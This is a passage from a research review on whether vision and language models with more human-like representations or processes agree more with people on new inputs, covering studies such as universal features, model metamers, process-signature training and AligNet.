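Researchers can also look for features that many models share, rather than comparing activations with human data. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined 162 vision models using 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object from the THINGS collection. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs, then summarised the similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a value of zero or more. One dimension might have high values for animals, and another for red things.

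The universality of a dimension measures how consistently it reappears in other models. The researchers paired each of a model's dimensions with one dimension in every other model, choosing the pairs that gave the best overall match. A dimension's universality is the average of its squared cosines with its partners, corrected for chance. If its cosines with partners in two other models are 0.9 and 0.5, its universality before the correction is (0.81 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.53. Corrected scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. The most universal dimensions usually corresponded to a recognisable concept, while for the least universal, people could rarely say what the photographs with high values had in common.

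Models with higher average universality tended to better predict people's odd-one-out choices (correlation 0.76) and activity in a visual area of the brain in two macaques (correlation 0.74). The researchers also split each model's dimensions in half by universality. The more universal half matched 42% of people's choices, and the less universal half matched 37%.

The universality scores use no human data, so nothing in their calculation guarantees that they correlate with human choices. They were also almost uncorrelated with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) and model size (0.08), so general capability is unlikely to explain their correlation with human choices.

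However, one family of models may account for some of the correlation. The set includes 25 networks that each learned a single narrow task, such as removing noise from images, and all had low universality. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that this family also matched brain activity worse than all other models. If these networks also match human choices poorly, they would raise the correlation even if universality made no difference among the other models.

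The study measured agreement with people, but it used photographs from the same collection that the researchers used to calculate universality. When they recalculated universality with cluttered scenes, the models kept roughly the same ranking (a correlation of 0.81), but they did not test whether universality predicts people's judgments of those scenes. They also report that further training on human similarity judgments, a method called AligNet, increased universality in eight of nine models.

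### Varying how a model learns

Existing models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference makes one more human-like. For instance, the generative model that did best on the strange digits made by Golan and colleagues also had a different design from the other models. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained new networks that had the same design and differed only in what they learned to do.

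A discriminative network learns to predict the label y of an image x, while a generative one learns which images are likely. The two goals add up to learning how likely each combination of image and label is:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x).

The researchers weighted the generative term, log p(x), by α and the discriminative term by 1 − α, and rescaled the generative term so that the two had comparable effects on training. They trained networks with 11 values of α, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative), and compared the networks with people on six tests.

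| Test | Training images | Most human-like α |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on the parts of an image that people find informative | ImageNet | 0.3 |
| Judging how glossy a surface is | Computer-generated surfaces | 0.5 |
| Making the same errors on distorted images (error consistency) | ImageNet | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Judging which of two distorted patches looks more like the original | ImageNet | 0.6 |
| Being uncertain about the same images | CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs | 0.8 |
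| Using shape instead of texture | ImageNet | Shape use rises with α |

Mixtures beat both extremes on most of the tests, but the best mixture varied. Some of the variation may come from the training images, which differed between tests. Even among the networks trained on ImageNet, though, those that most resembled people in which parts of an image they relied on had an α of about 0.3, while error consistency on distorted images was highest at an α between 0.5 and 0.6. The networks with the most human-like processing by one measure therefore did not make the most human-like errors on unfamiliar inputs.

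For the shape test, too, Chang Ortega and colleagues put the best mixture between 0.5 and 0.6, but they report that the networks' use of shape increased steadily with α. They left the purely generative network out of part of this analysis because it had not learned to categorise images. Their optimum probably reflects accuracy as well as the use of shape, so this test only weakly supports a peak in the middle of the range.

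The gloss test shows how comparing existing models can mislead. An earlier study found that a generative network predicted people's judgments of gloss better than a discriminative network of a different design. When the networks shared the same design, the purely discriminative one did better than the purely generative one, and a mixture did better than both.

### Concepts in language models

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open language models with people on 128 concepts, such as lion, banjo and car. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two concepts was more similar to a third, and used the answers to build a 30-dimensional map in which similar concepts lie close together. The human map came from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices people had made about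 pictures.

To compare the maps, they rotated, shifted and rescaled the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible. The score is

R² = 1 − (remaining squared distance / total squared variation in the human map),

so a perfect match scores 1. The strongest predictor of this score was instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Larger models and those with more training data also tended to score higher.

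The scores were closely related to general capability. They had a correlation of 0.74 with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, and 0.71 with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but only 0.36 with MUSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. If more human-like models also agreed more with people on new questions, general capability might explain both the higher scores and the agreement. Researchers would need to compare models of similar capability to rule this out.

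Part of the relationship may come from the test itself. A model that follows instructions poorly might answer the similarity questions almost at random, and its map would then look unlike people's no matter how it represents the concepts. The similarity scores had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on an instruction-following test, which fits this explanation.

Two other results suggest that capability only partly explains the scores. Several open models scored higher than GPT-5.4, which is far more capable. fastText also scored notably high, although it cannot answer questions. In the study by Chen and colleagues, fastText, whose similarities between familiar words are human-like, was also the best at predicting people's choices about invented words. But its use of letter sequences is a particular advantage with invented words, so this single case is only suggestive.

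Larger models had more human-like maps of concepts, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and score. However, Oh and colleagues found that larger models are generally worse at predicting how long people take to read words, especially rare ones. Although the two studies tested different sets of models, a human-like map of concepts doesn't seem to guarantee human-like expectations about the next word.

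Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 words for emotions and found mostly the same predictors, so the predictors are not limited to objects. However, neither analysis used a model's similarity to people on one set of words to predict its responses to another, so the study is not a test on new inputs.

### Learning about new images

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) came closer to such a test. In one task, 91 people learned by trial and error which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like the thing in each picture. For example, one dinosaur might like metal things and the other everything else. In a second task, 82 people chose between two pictures that earned different numbers of points. No picture appeared twice, so participants had to apply what they had learned to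 new pictures.

The researchers tested the representations of 86 existing networks. On each trial, they fitted a simple statistical model to the network's representations of the earlier pictures and the feedback on them, then used it to predict the participant's next choice. They measured success as

R² = 1 − (model's negative log-likelihood / negative log-likelihood of guessing).

For instance, if guessing between two options has an error of 0.69 and the model has an error of 0.52, R² is about 0.25. R² therefore measured agreement with people's choices, including their mistakes, on a task none of the networks had been trained to do. The pictures were new to the task but showed ordinary things that people and most networks would recognise.

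Networks that matched people's odd-one-out choices better also predicted people's learning better. The correlation was 0.54 using the original representations and 0.61 after fitting them to odd-one-out data. This is the most direct support for the idea that human-like representations predict responses in a new task, but the two measures are not independent. The pictures came from THINGS, and the researchers based the rules participants had to learn on people's odd-one-out choices about them. A network with human-like similarities would learn such rules easily. With similarity judgments from an unrelated source, the correlation was only 0.35.

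In contrast, networks that relied on the same parts of an image as people tended to predict people's learning worse, with a correlation of −0.48. Using the right parts of an image may help a network recognise an object without helping it group objects by meaning.

Model size and the number of training images also predicted success, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.52, so resemblance may partly be a proxy for better training. Across all the networks, closeness to the human-derived features behind the rules predicted success, with a correlation of 0.67. This relationship was reversed when Demircan and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of networks that had learned from the same images by different methods. Networks that learned to match images with captions always predicted people's choices better than networks of the same size that learned from images alone, even though the image-only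 networks had representations closer to the human-derived features.

The researchers also tested three sets of networks that others had trained further on human data to make them more human-like. None of the methods consistently improved predictions of people's choices, and one made the predictions worse.

### Inputs that only the model recognises

The strongest evidence against relying on representational similarity comes from images and sounds designed to expose differences between models and people. Two different inputs are metamers for a system if it responds to them in the same way. Some mixtures of coloured light, for example, are physically different but look identical to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for artificial networks and tested whether people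 could recognise them.

A program makes a metamer of a dog photograph by adjusting random noise, as Golan and colleagues did for their digits, until the activations in a chosen layer nearly match those for the photograph. Each later layer in these networks depends only on the earlier ones, so matching one layer also matches all the layers after it. The network therefore labels the new image "dog" as well. If the network ignores the same differences between images as people do, people should also see a dog.

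People chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They did well with metamers from early layers. They did little better than guessing with metamers from the last layers of all ten standard vision networks in the first experiments, and these metamers often looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and two networks that recognised spoken words also produced unrecognisable metamers.

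The network gives the metamer the same label as the original image, so when people can't recognise the metamer, they and the network disagree on an unfamiliar input. Metamers are an extreme case because the program matches the network's response to the original image without keeping the new image recognisable to people. They show how far a network's responses can differ from people's, and ordinary unfamiliar images would probably cause less disagreement.

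Scores for predicting brain activity were a poor guide to this failure. Three of the first five networks were among the top four on a standard brain-prediction benchmark. Feather and colleagues then compared 26 vision networks and found no significant correlation between how recognisable a network's metamers were and its scores for any of four visual areas. Two areas showed a modest positive correlation, but with 26 networks and a correction for four tests, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would have been significant. The scores may therefore explain some of the variation in recognisability. They clearly do not explain most of it, since the measures were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.92 in one area. The results for 17 hearing networks were similar, with a correlation of −0.06 across the auditory cortex.

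Accuracy on out-of-distribution images predicted recognisability no better, with a correlation of about −0.17 on each of two standard tests. Those tests measure how often a network classifies distorted images correctly, while metamers show which meaningless images it treats as meaningful.

Newer brain-scan studies help explain why the scores are so uninformative. *Only Brains Align with Brains* finds that many different vision models match human brain activity about equally well. The best models predict a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's responses do, so the scores make it hard to tell models apart. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that trained networks and networks with random parameters sometimes predict brain responses equally well, although they capture different parts of the response. A network with random parameters has learned nothing about objects,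 so a trained network's equal score is poor evidence that it recognizes objects as people do.

Feather and colleagues also made networks more human-like or brain-like in two ways, and neither brought the expected gain in agreement with people. Standard vision networks rely more on texture than people do. Training on pictures with misleading textures makes them rely more on shape, but the metamers of networks trained this way were no easier for people to recognise. Another network began with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex of primates. Its metamers were much less recognisable than those of a network with a simple filter that removes fine detail before the network shrinks the image, although the two networks were equally robust to small misleading changes.

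Training networks on images with small misleading changes made the networks' metamers more recognisable, but never as recognisable as ordinary photographs. Among these networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

The best predictor Feather and colleagues found of whether people would recognise a network's metamers was whether other networks recognised them. The metamers were new inputs, and when other networks failed to recognise them, people usually failed too. This fits the finding by Mahner and colleagues that features shared by many models match human judgments better than features peculiar to one.

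A follow-up, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), created images that were metamers for several networks at once. Some combinations of networks produced images that people could recognise, and about 25 other networks also recognised these images well, even when the images came from late layers. Nobody appears to have repeated the original human experiments with the much larger vision models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether those models' metamers would be easier to recognise.

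## Whether training a model on human process carries over to new tasks

Mahner and colleagues found that models whose features recur in many other models tend to match people's judgments better. This correlation does not show what happens when researchers deliberately make a model more human-like. Two recent studies did so and then tested the models beyond their training. Rmus and colleagues trained language models to reproduce human process signatures, but the benefit disappeared on other tasks. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained vision models to judge similarity as people do, and these models also agreed more with people on new sets of judgments (*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, 2025).

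### Training on process signatures

Process signatures distinguished people from AI agents even on tasks where scores barely did. Rmus and colleagues then tried to remove this difference through training. They chose three tasks that they could present as text. The first was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Namazova and colleagues had also used to test Centaur. The second was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people choose ten times from four decks of cards that differ in risk and reward. The third was the information sampling task, in which people spend points to turn over numbered tiles, then say which of two rows has the higher values.

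The researchers fine-tuned five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. The first was ordinary imitation, which trains a model to predict each choice a person made. Small errors can add up over a session, so a model that predicts single choices fairly well may still repeat itself much more than people do. The second method, process training, adds a penalty for missing the human average on each signature:

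loss = imitation error + λ × Σₖ wₖ [(fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ]².

The imitation error is the negative log-likelihood of people's choices. For signature k, fₖ is the model's value over a simulated session, μₖ is people's average and σₖ is their standard deviation. Dividing by σₖ puts the signatures on one scale, and squaring makes large misses count for much more than small ones. The weight wₖ can be higher for signatures that improve slowly, and λ sets how much the whole penalty counts relative to imitation.

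Suppose a model has just chosen deck C in the gambling task and now gives decks A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. Its tendency to repeat a choice on this trial is 0.30, the probability of C. Its tendency to choose a good deck is 0.75, the combined probability of C and D, the less risky decks. The training program averages each tendency over the session. If the model's average tendency to repeat were 0.30, and people averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20, this signature would add (−0.10 / 0.20)², or 0.25, to the penalty before weighting.

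The program uses probabilities here because they change smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can find which parameter changes lower the penalty. It then draws one deck at random according to the probabilities, adds the result to the text and prompts the model for the next choice. Process training therefore differs from imitation in a second way, because imitation uses only sessions that people produced, while process training also makes the model continue from its own choices. Centaur often did this badly in open-loop simulation, so some of the benefit may come from this practice and not from the signatures.

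Rmus and colleagues trained each model on about half of their 97 participants and compared it with the rest. The distance for a signature is the difference between the model's average and people's, divided by a typical standard deviation. The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish people from models that had not been fine-tuned, then recorded how often it labelled a fine-tuned model's session as human. The table shows averages over the five model sizes.

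| Signatures used in the test | Distance after imitation | Distance after process training | Labelled human after imitation | Labelled human after process training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those used in process training | 0.40 | 0.22 | 42% | 66% |
| Others from the same task | 0.38 | 0.36 | 34% | 39% |
| Those of a different task | 0.62 | 0.66 | 17% | 20% |

The first row mainly confirms that the training worked, because the distance is almost the same quantity that the penalty reduces. The signatures left out of training are a better test, and on those, process training's advantage over imitation nearly disappeared. The effect on them varied by model size: process training brought the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters closer to people than imitation did, made almost no difference at 32 billion, and left the models with 7 and 70 billion further away.

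The team tried three ways of dividing the signatures into trained and left-out sets, and process training kept some advantage over imitation on the left-out signatures each time. In the first division, the distances were 0.32 after process training and 0.66 after imitation. These figures are for the smallest model, which benefited most from process training, so the result may not hold for the larger models.

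A second measure, energy distance, compares whole distributions, so it also reflects how much sessions vary. On the left-out signatures, it averaged 0.40 after process training and 0.30 after imitation, so process training did worse. This may be because the penalty depends only on averages, so a model could avoid it by making every session typical, even though real people differ widely.

On a different task, the penalty did not reduce the distance compared with imitation, but training on human choices may still have helped. Without fine-tuning, the smallest model had an average distance of 0.86. When the researchers trained it on one task and tested it on another, the distance was 0.73 after process training and 0.63 after imitation. They report no such baseline for the larger versions.

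The classifier is a rough measure of human-likeness. It had learned to separate people from eight models that had not been fine-tuned, so a model could pass partly by being unlike those eight. After process training, the largest model passed in 90.5% of sessions on the trained signatures, although its distance from people was the greatest of the five models.

The study covers three short tasks and one pool of online participants, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about process in general. The test on a different task measured signatures again, not whether the model made the same choices as people. It therefore shows that human-like signatures did not carry over between these tasks, but agreement with people's choices might have.

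### Teaching vision models human similarities

The vision study used a three-step method called AligNet. Much of the detail comes from a longer preprint with the same title as the study (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024).

The first step creates a teacher model that imitates human judgments. The researchers started with SigLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, and 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made about objects in the THINGS collection. They replaced each of the network's activation vectors x with Wx + b, choosing the matrix W and vector b so that similarities between the new vectors predicted people's choices. A penalty kept W close to a uniform rescaling, which preserved most of the fine distinctions the network had already learned.

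A statistical model estimated how likely people were to choose each of the three pictures, and the teacher was trained to match those probabilities rather than just the pictures people chose. Its agreement with people's choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, compared with a human ceiling of 66.7%.

In the second step, the teacher judged ten million triplets of photographs from ImageNet. Two photographs in each triplet came from one cluster of similar pictures and the third came from another. The probability that pictures i and j are the most similar pair is

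exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)],

where s is the similarity score of a pair. If the teacher gives okapi and giraffe a score of 3, okapi and zebra 2, and zebra and giraffe 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The zebra is then the most likely odd one out, but the other answers remain possible.

In the third step, the researchers fine-tuned other vision networks, the students, to match the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving their parameters far from the original values. All the human data in AligNet are choices, so the method does not train a network on how people reach a judgment. It is still relevant to human-like processing because it reorganises the internal similarities that the network uses in later tasks.

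### Agreement with people on new judgments

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The three things in each triplet came from one, two or three categories. As a control, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with the original SigLIP as the teacher, so the students learned nothing from human judgments. The table gives averages over seven students. Its figures for human agreement compare each person with the majority of the other participants.

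| Triplet | Original networks | Fine-tuned without human judgments | Fine-tuned with AligNet | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 61.9% |
| Three things from one category | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 89.2% |

For triplets from three different categories, about 10 points of the gain came from copying the teacher and 13 from the human judgments. For triplets within one category, copying accounted for about 6 points of the 9-point gain. Human judgments therefore helped most with the broad comparisons that dominate the THINGS data.

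Two of the AligNet averages are higher than the human figures, but this does not mean the networks are more human-like than people. The researchers scored each network against the majority of participants, so a network that always gave the most popular answer would score 100%. Individual people score lower because they often give a less popular answer.

The improvement extended to other ways of asking about similarity. In one earlier study, people arranged pictures on a screen so that similar things lay close together. The average correlation between the students' similarities and people's rose from 0.23 to 0.75, compared with 0.46 for the control. In another, people rated the similarity of pairs of pictures on a scale. AligNet helped with a broad mix of objects and with animals and cars, but made no clear difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest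 this is because THINGS contains fewer concepts of those kinds.

Fine-tuning with AligNet also made the networks' uncertainty track human response times more closely. The researchers measured uncertainty as the entropy of a network's three probabilities. For triplets from three different categories, Muttenthaler and colleagues report correlations with response times between −0.01 and 0.18 before fine-tuning and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. The preprint's supplement gives the later values as close to 0.4, which would still be a clear improvement.

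The training used no response times, but as with Centaur, the match with them could follow from predicting choices well. The teacher had learned from estimates of how people's choices would split, and people took longer on triplets they disagreed about.

The researchers then looked for pictures on which the AligNet and control versions of one network disagreed most. They chose 200 pairs, each from a single category, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the content of the two pictures was. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarity scores. Their correlation with the control's scores was −0.12, which was not significantly different from zero. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that had higher AligNet similarity scores.

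The two versions differed only in whether the teacher had learned from people, so this is good evidence that the human judgments caused the difference. The size of the effect is less certain. Participants had instructions to ignore superficial visual features, while the control seems to have been sensitive to differences such as colour versus black and white. People asked about overall appearance might have agreed with the control more often.

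These tests used new people, new judgments and some new kinds of question, but the pictures were mostly ordinary. The photographs in the researchers' own set came from ImageNet, which also supplied the fine-tuning pictures. The results show that training on human similarity judgments carries over to other similarity judgments about ordinary things, which is a weaker result than agreement with people on strange inputs.

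### Gains in accuracy

Fine-tuning with AligNet also improved accuracy when the test pictures differed from the training pictures. In the BREEDS tests, a simple classifier on top of the network might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds as dogs. Every network improved on these tests. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people handle better, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5.

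The gains were smaller for blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures (1.8 points) and for sketches, sculptures and other renditions (1.4 points). The SigLIP students became slightly worse on both. A newer network, SigLIP2, gained almost nothing or lost accuracy on the tests with altered ImageNet pictures, probably because it was already strong.

None of these tests compares the networks' errors with people's. People can recognise most of the photographs in ImageNet-A, so higher accuracy there probably means more agreement with people. But on heavily corrupted pictures, where people make mistakes too, a network could become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

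It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from human judgments. The team used the control to test classifiers that see only one example of each category. Most of the accuracy gain there came from copying the SigLIP teacher, and the human judgments added a small but significant amount. AligNet beat the control in 80 of 110 comparisons. The team does not report the control for the tests with shifted pictures.

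The BREEDS tests also use ImageNet categories, and fine-tuning had drawn on photographs from the whole of ImageNet. The network had therefore probably processed pictures of poodles before the test, and the new breeds were new only to the classifier on top. A network trained only on AligNet, starting from random parameters, did about as well as the other fine-tuned networks on two of the four BREEDS tests. But with one example per category, its accuracy on ImageNet was only about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP. Accuracy on BREEDS thus depends mainly on the broad category structure that networks learn from AligNet.

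Research that makes networks more brain-like often has the same gap between accuracy and agreement. *Monkey upload* trains vision networks to produce activations more like those in the macaque visual system, aiming to make the networks more robust. It notes that earlier such studies mainly reported better task performance and greater resistance to corrupted or misleading images.

### Learning from people's descriptions

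Another method gives a model people's descriptions of a problem. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to play a game on grids of 16 squares. The player starts with one red square showing and tries to uncover the rest while uncovering as few white squares as possible.

The game used two kinds of grid. For the first kind, the researchers showed a series of people a grid with one square hidden and asked what colour that square should be if a very simple rule had produced the grid. They passed each person's answer on to the next person, and the grids came to reflect the patterns people expect. For the second kind, the answers came from a neural network trained on the human grids. The network could predict a hidden square with over 99% accuracy, so the two kinds of grid had similar statistics.

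People played better on the human grids, but an ordinary network played better on the machine-made ones, even though it had trained only on human grids. Kumar and colleagues then trained the network to also predict, as it played, a vector that summarised a description of the grid. When people had written the descriptions, the network improved on new human grids and got worse on machine-made ones, so its pattern of success now resembled people's.

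Descriptions that only listed the position of every red square did not have this effect. The researchers also used short computer programs that could draw each grid, but these clearly produced the human pattern only when the system that wrote them could save and reuse routines. One of these routines drew a pattern that a person had described as a "U shape". Abstract concepts therefore seem to have mattered more than whether the description was in words or code.

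The lower performance on machine-made grids is informative because general improvement would not cause it. It is also one of the few cases in which training on human abstractions made behaviour more human-like on material outside the training set. But the researchers compared average performance on the two kinds of grid, not which squares people and networks chose on a particular grid. A network that had only become more specialised in human grids might show the same averages.

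*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) uses human judgments more directly. Its model expresses possible rules in ordinary language, then translates them into code to calculate how well they fit the examples. The researchers tune the model's prior, its initial preference for some rules over others, until its judgments match people's. This training doesn't require people to write descriptions. A prior over rules could be useful well beyond the original examples because it can apply to any problem whose solution the model can state in words.

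### Why the results differ

One explanation for the contrast is that the penalty constrains a model much less than AligNet's training does. The penalty used six signatures in the gambling task and two in each of the others. Many strategies produce the same few averages, so a model can match them without adopting anything like the human strategy. AligNet's students had to match millions of relationships among a thousand kinds of thing, and those relationships affect how a network groups almost any picture. Consistent with this explanation, matching the trained signatures brought the models hardly any closer to people on the signatures left out of training, even though both sets came from the same tasks and the same pool of people.

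The studies also measured improvement against different baselines. Rmus and colleagues compared process training with training to imitate the same people's choices, so both versions of their model learned from human data, whereas the control in the vision study learned nothing from human judgments. In the language models, the extra benefit of the process penalty failed to carry over, so the contrast between the studies doesn't mean that human data helped in one and failed in the other.

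AligNet had far more human data, but quantity alone cannot explain its success. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned two of the networks directly on the 4.7 million human choices, their accuracy with one example per category was nearly always lower than the original networks'. The fine-tuned networks also matched people's THINGS choices less well than they did after AligNet. The human choices covered only 1,854 pictures, and fine-tuning on them directly led to overfitting. AligNet kept most of its gain in accuracy even when the team used only a hundredth of the ImageNet photographs or of the generated triplets.

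The variety of experiments in the training data may matter more than the number of participants. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes repeatedly doubling the training data while keeping all 160 experiments in it. The largest model's error on familiar experiments fell by 0.016 after the first doubling but only 0.008 after the fourth. The paper concludes that the range of experiments limits these models more than model size does, though it cannot rule out a limit in the training method. Rmus and colleagues similarly suggest that process training may need goals that several tasks share.

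The tests also differed in how closely they resembled the training. Moving from decks of cards to tiles changes the decision, the feedback and the signatures, whereas the new judgments in the vision study still mostly concerned how alike ordinary things are. AligNet's benefit was weaker for fruits, furniture and vegetables, and it almost disappeared for comparisons between small, distorted patches of an image. Fine-tuning changed the networks' agreement with people about which patches looked more alike by less than two percentage points in every category of distortion. This test used early layers, which AligNet changes least, so later layers might have shown a larger effect.

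Demircan and colleagues tested the three earlier methods on learning tasks, which are also far from the training task, and found no consistent improvement. They did not test AligNet, which had a larger effect on similarity judgments and might therefore transfer better.

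## How to test the link directly and rule out other explanations

No published study appears to have tested whether the models that search memory most like people in a fluency task also agree most with people on unfamiliar inputs. Paris-Colombo and colleagues compared models with people only on the animal category, and the other fluency studies of language models also used only ordinary categories. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with people on text versions of 13 psychological tasks, but it did not include a fluency task or separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

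A direct test would start by collecting lists of animals from people and many models. Researchers would score how closely each model matches people in clustering, switching and the frequency effect. They would then give people and models something new, such as naming excuses for being late or judging how typical an okapi is as an animal, and measure how well each model's responses agree with people's. Ruling out other reasons why the two scores might rise together is harder. In the next five steps, numbers without a named source are illustrative.

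### Step 1: Measure what drives the responses

A switch ratio describes a list but doesn't show what produced it. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to examine the process behind the list. It tests which features of a model best predict whether the model will answer an unfamiliar input correctly, mainly using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five tasks whose inner workings earlier research had at least partly uncovered.

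| Task | What the model has to do | What made the inputs unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Complete a sentence with the right one of two names | Names in another language, reworded sentences |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two limits | A different currency sign, typing errors |
| RAVEL | Recall facts, for example about cities | Another language, different worked examples |
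| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Different option symbols, distracting text |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction to withhold knowledge of Harry Potter | Longer prompts, reworded prompts |

The first task shows how their best method works. The model is given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". To do this, it has to determine whether the correct name came first or second. The researchers look for the part of the activations that represents this position by copying activations between sentences. If they copy the right part from a sentence whose answer is the second name into one whose answer is the first, the model should give the second name.

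To judge a new prompt, they copy its position activations into k familiar sentences that the model completes correctly. If the model answered the new prompt with the second name, each familiar sentence should now end with its own second name. The score is the average probability of this result:

score = (1/k) Σᵢ P(name in the copied position | sentence i with the copied activations).

A high score means the model's answer follows from the position alone, not from accidental details of the new prompt. Huang and colleagues call this method counterfactual simulation.

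The researchers tested the methods on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and scored them by AUROC, so guessing would score 0.5. On familiar prices, a probe that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt scored 0.955, better than counterfactual simulation at 0.907. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings. On the familiar MMLU questions, it scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for the model's own confidence. Those questions range from law to algebra and share little except their format, so the researchers had only a rough idea of the mechanism.

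Huang and colleagues studied how a model's mechanism relates to its own correctness and did not compare the model with people. A model that reliably finds the right name will disagree with people wherever they make mistakes. The findings are still useful for choosing a process measure, because features that merely accompany correct answers on familiar inputs often stop predicting them on unfamiliar ones. Some features in early layers also predicted correctness poorly, even though they strongly affected the answers, probably because the model computes them just as easily when it goes on to make a mistake.

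Researchers can give people and models the same cue, although they cannot copy activations between people. Leckie and colleagues cite evidence that a word like "river" helps people retrieve "crocodile". Researchers could show such a word partway through the animal fluency task, then record how often people and each model move to the cued group of animals and how soon they leave it. Steering could then show whether the features behind a model's ordinary switches between groups also produce its response to the cue.

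The process score should compare the size of each effect as well as its direction. In one task that Hou and colleagues used, participants see a series of letters and decide whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Both people and models made more false alarms on near misses than on ordinary letters. But models made false alarms on 33% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. If the score used only direction, the models would have matched people on this effect.

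### Step 2: Check that the comparison can identify the right model

Even with a good process measure, a statistical comparison may identify the wrong model as the most human-like. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often this happens by simulating data whose source they knew. They took 20 vision models and adjusted each one's activations to predict 4.5 million odd-one-out choices that people made about photographs. They also added enough randomness to make each model's choices as inconsistent as people's.

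Avitan and Golan then used each model in turn to generate choices, fitted all 20 original models to those choices from scratch, and checked whether the source model predicted new choices best. Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. With a few thousand choices for fitting, they identified it in fewer than 20% of simulations. With 100,000 the figure was still below 50%, and with 4.2 million it was below 80%. The mistakes were systematic, since one version of CLIP often predicted the choices best when another model had produced them. When they added ten more models, the success rate levelled off at about 70%.

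The problem comes from the fitting, which can make quite different models look alike. If a model represents each picture with 1,000 numbers, the adjustment has a million free weights. With fewer weights, the researchers identified the source more often, but the models predicted people's choices less well. Giving every model the same number of weights did not help. Studies that fit many weights can therefore find an excellent predictor of human choices without finding the most human-like model. Real comparisons are harder still, because the data come from people and the source is therefore not among the candidate models.

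The percentages are specific to these models and this task, but researchers could run the same check on a fluency study before using any human data. They would treat one model's lists and answers as if people had produced them, then score the other models and a fresh set of responses from that model. The fresh set should score highest on both process and agreement. The switch ratio alone would probably fail this check, since several models could easily share a ratio of 0.40.

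Avitan and Golan recommend testing models on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs chosen to make models disagree. Reznik and colleagues took two precautions with such inputs that would also suit a study using words instead of images. They made their images with a program trained on real photographs, which kept the images recognisable enough for people to agree on what they showed. When they assessed further classifiers, they left out seven that were closely related to the ones used to make the images. Researchers working with words could likewise use one group of models to choose the questions and then test unrelated ones.

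Models that perform almost identically on ordinary inputs can perform very differently on unfamiliar ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small final layer. On an ordinary test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same answer to 93% of the questions on average. The paper also tested them on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%.

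People find such sentences easy, so accuracy on them is a reasonable stand-in for agreement with people. Ordinary fit could hardly have predicted which runs would do well, so a measure of process could add information. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work showing that the runs that handled such sentences better differed internally from those that relied on shared words. However, the researchers sorted the runs by their results before comparing them. A stricter test would measure a new run's process first and then predict its result.

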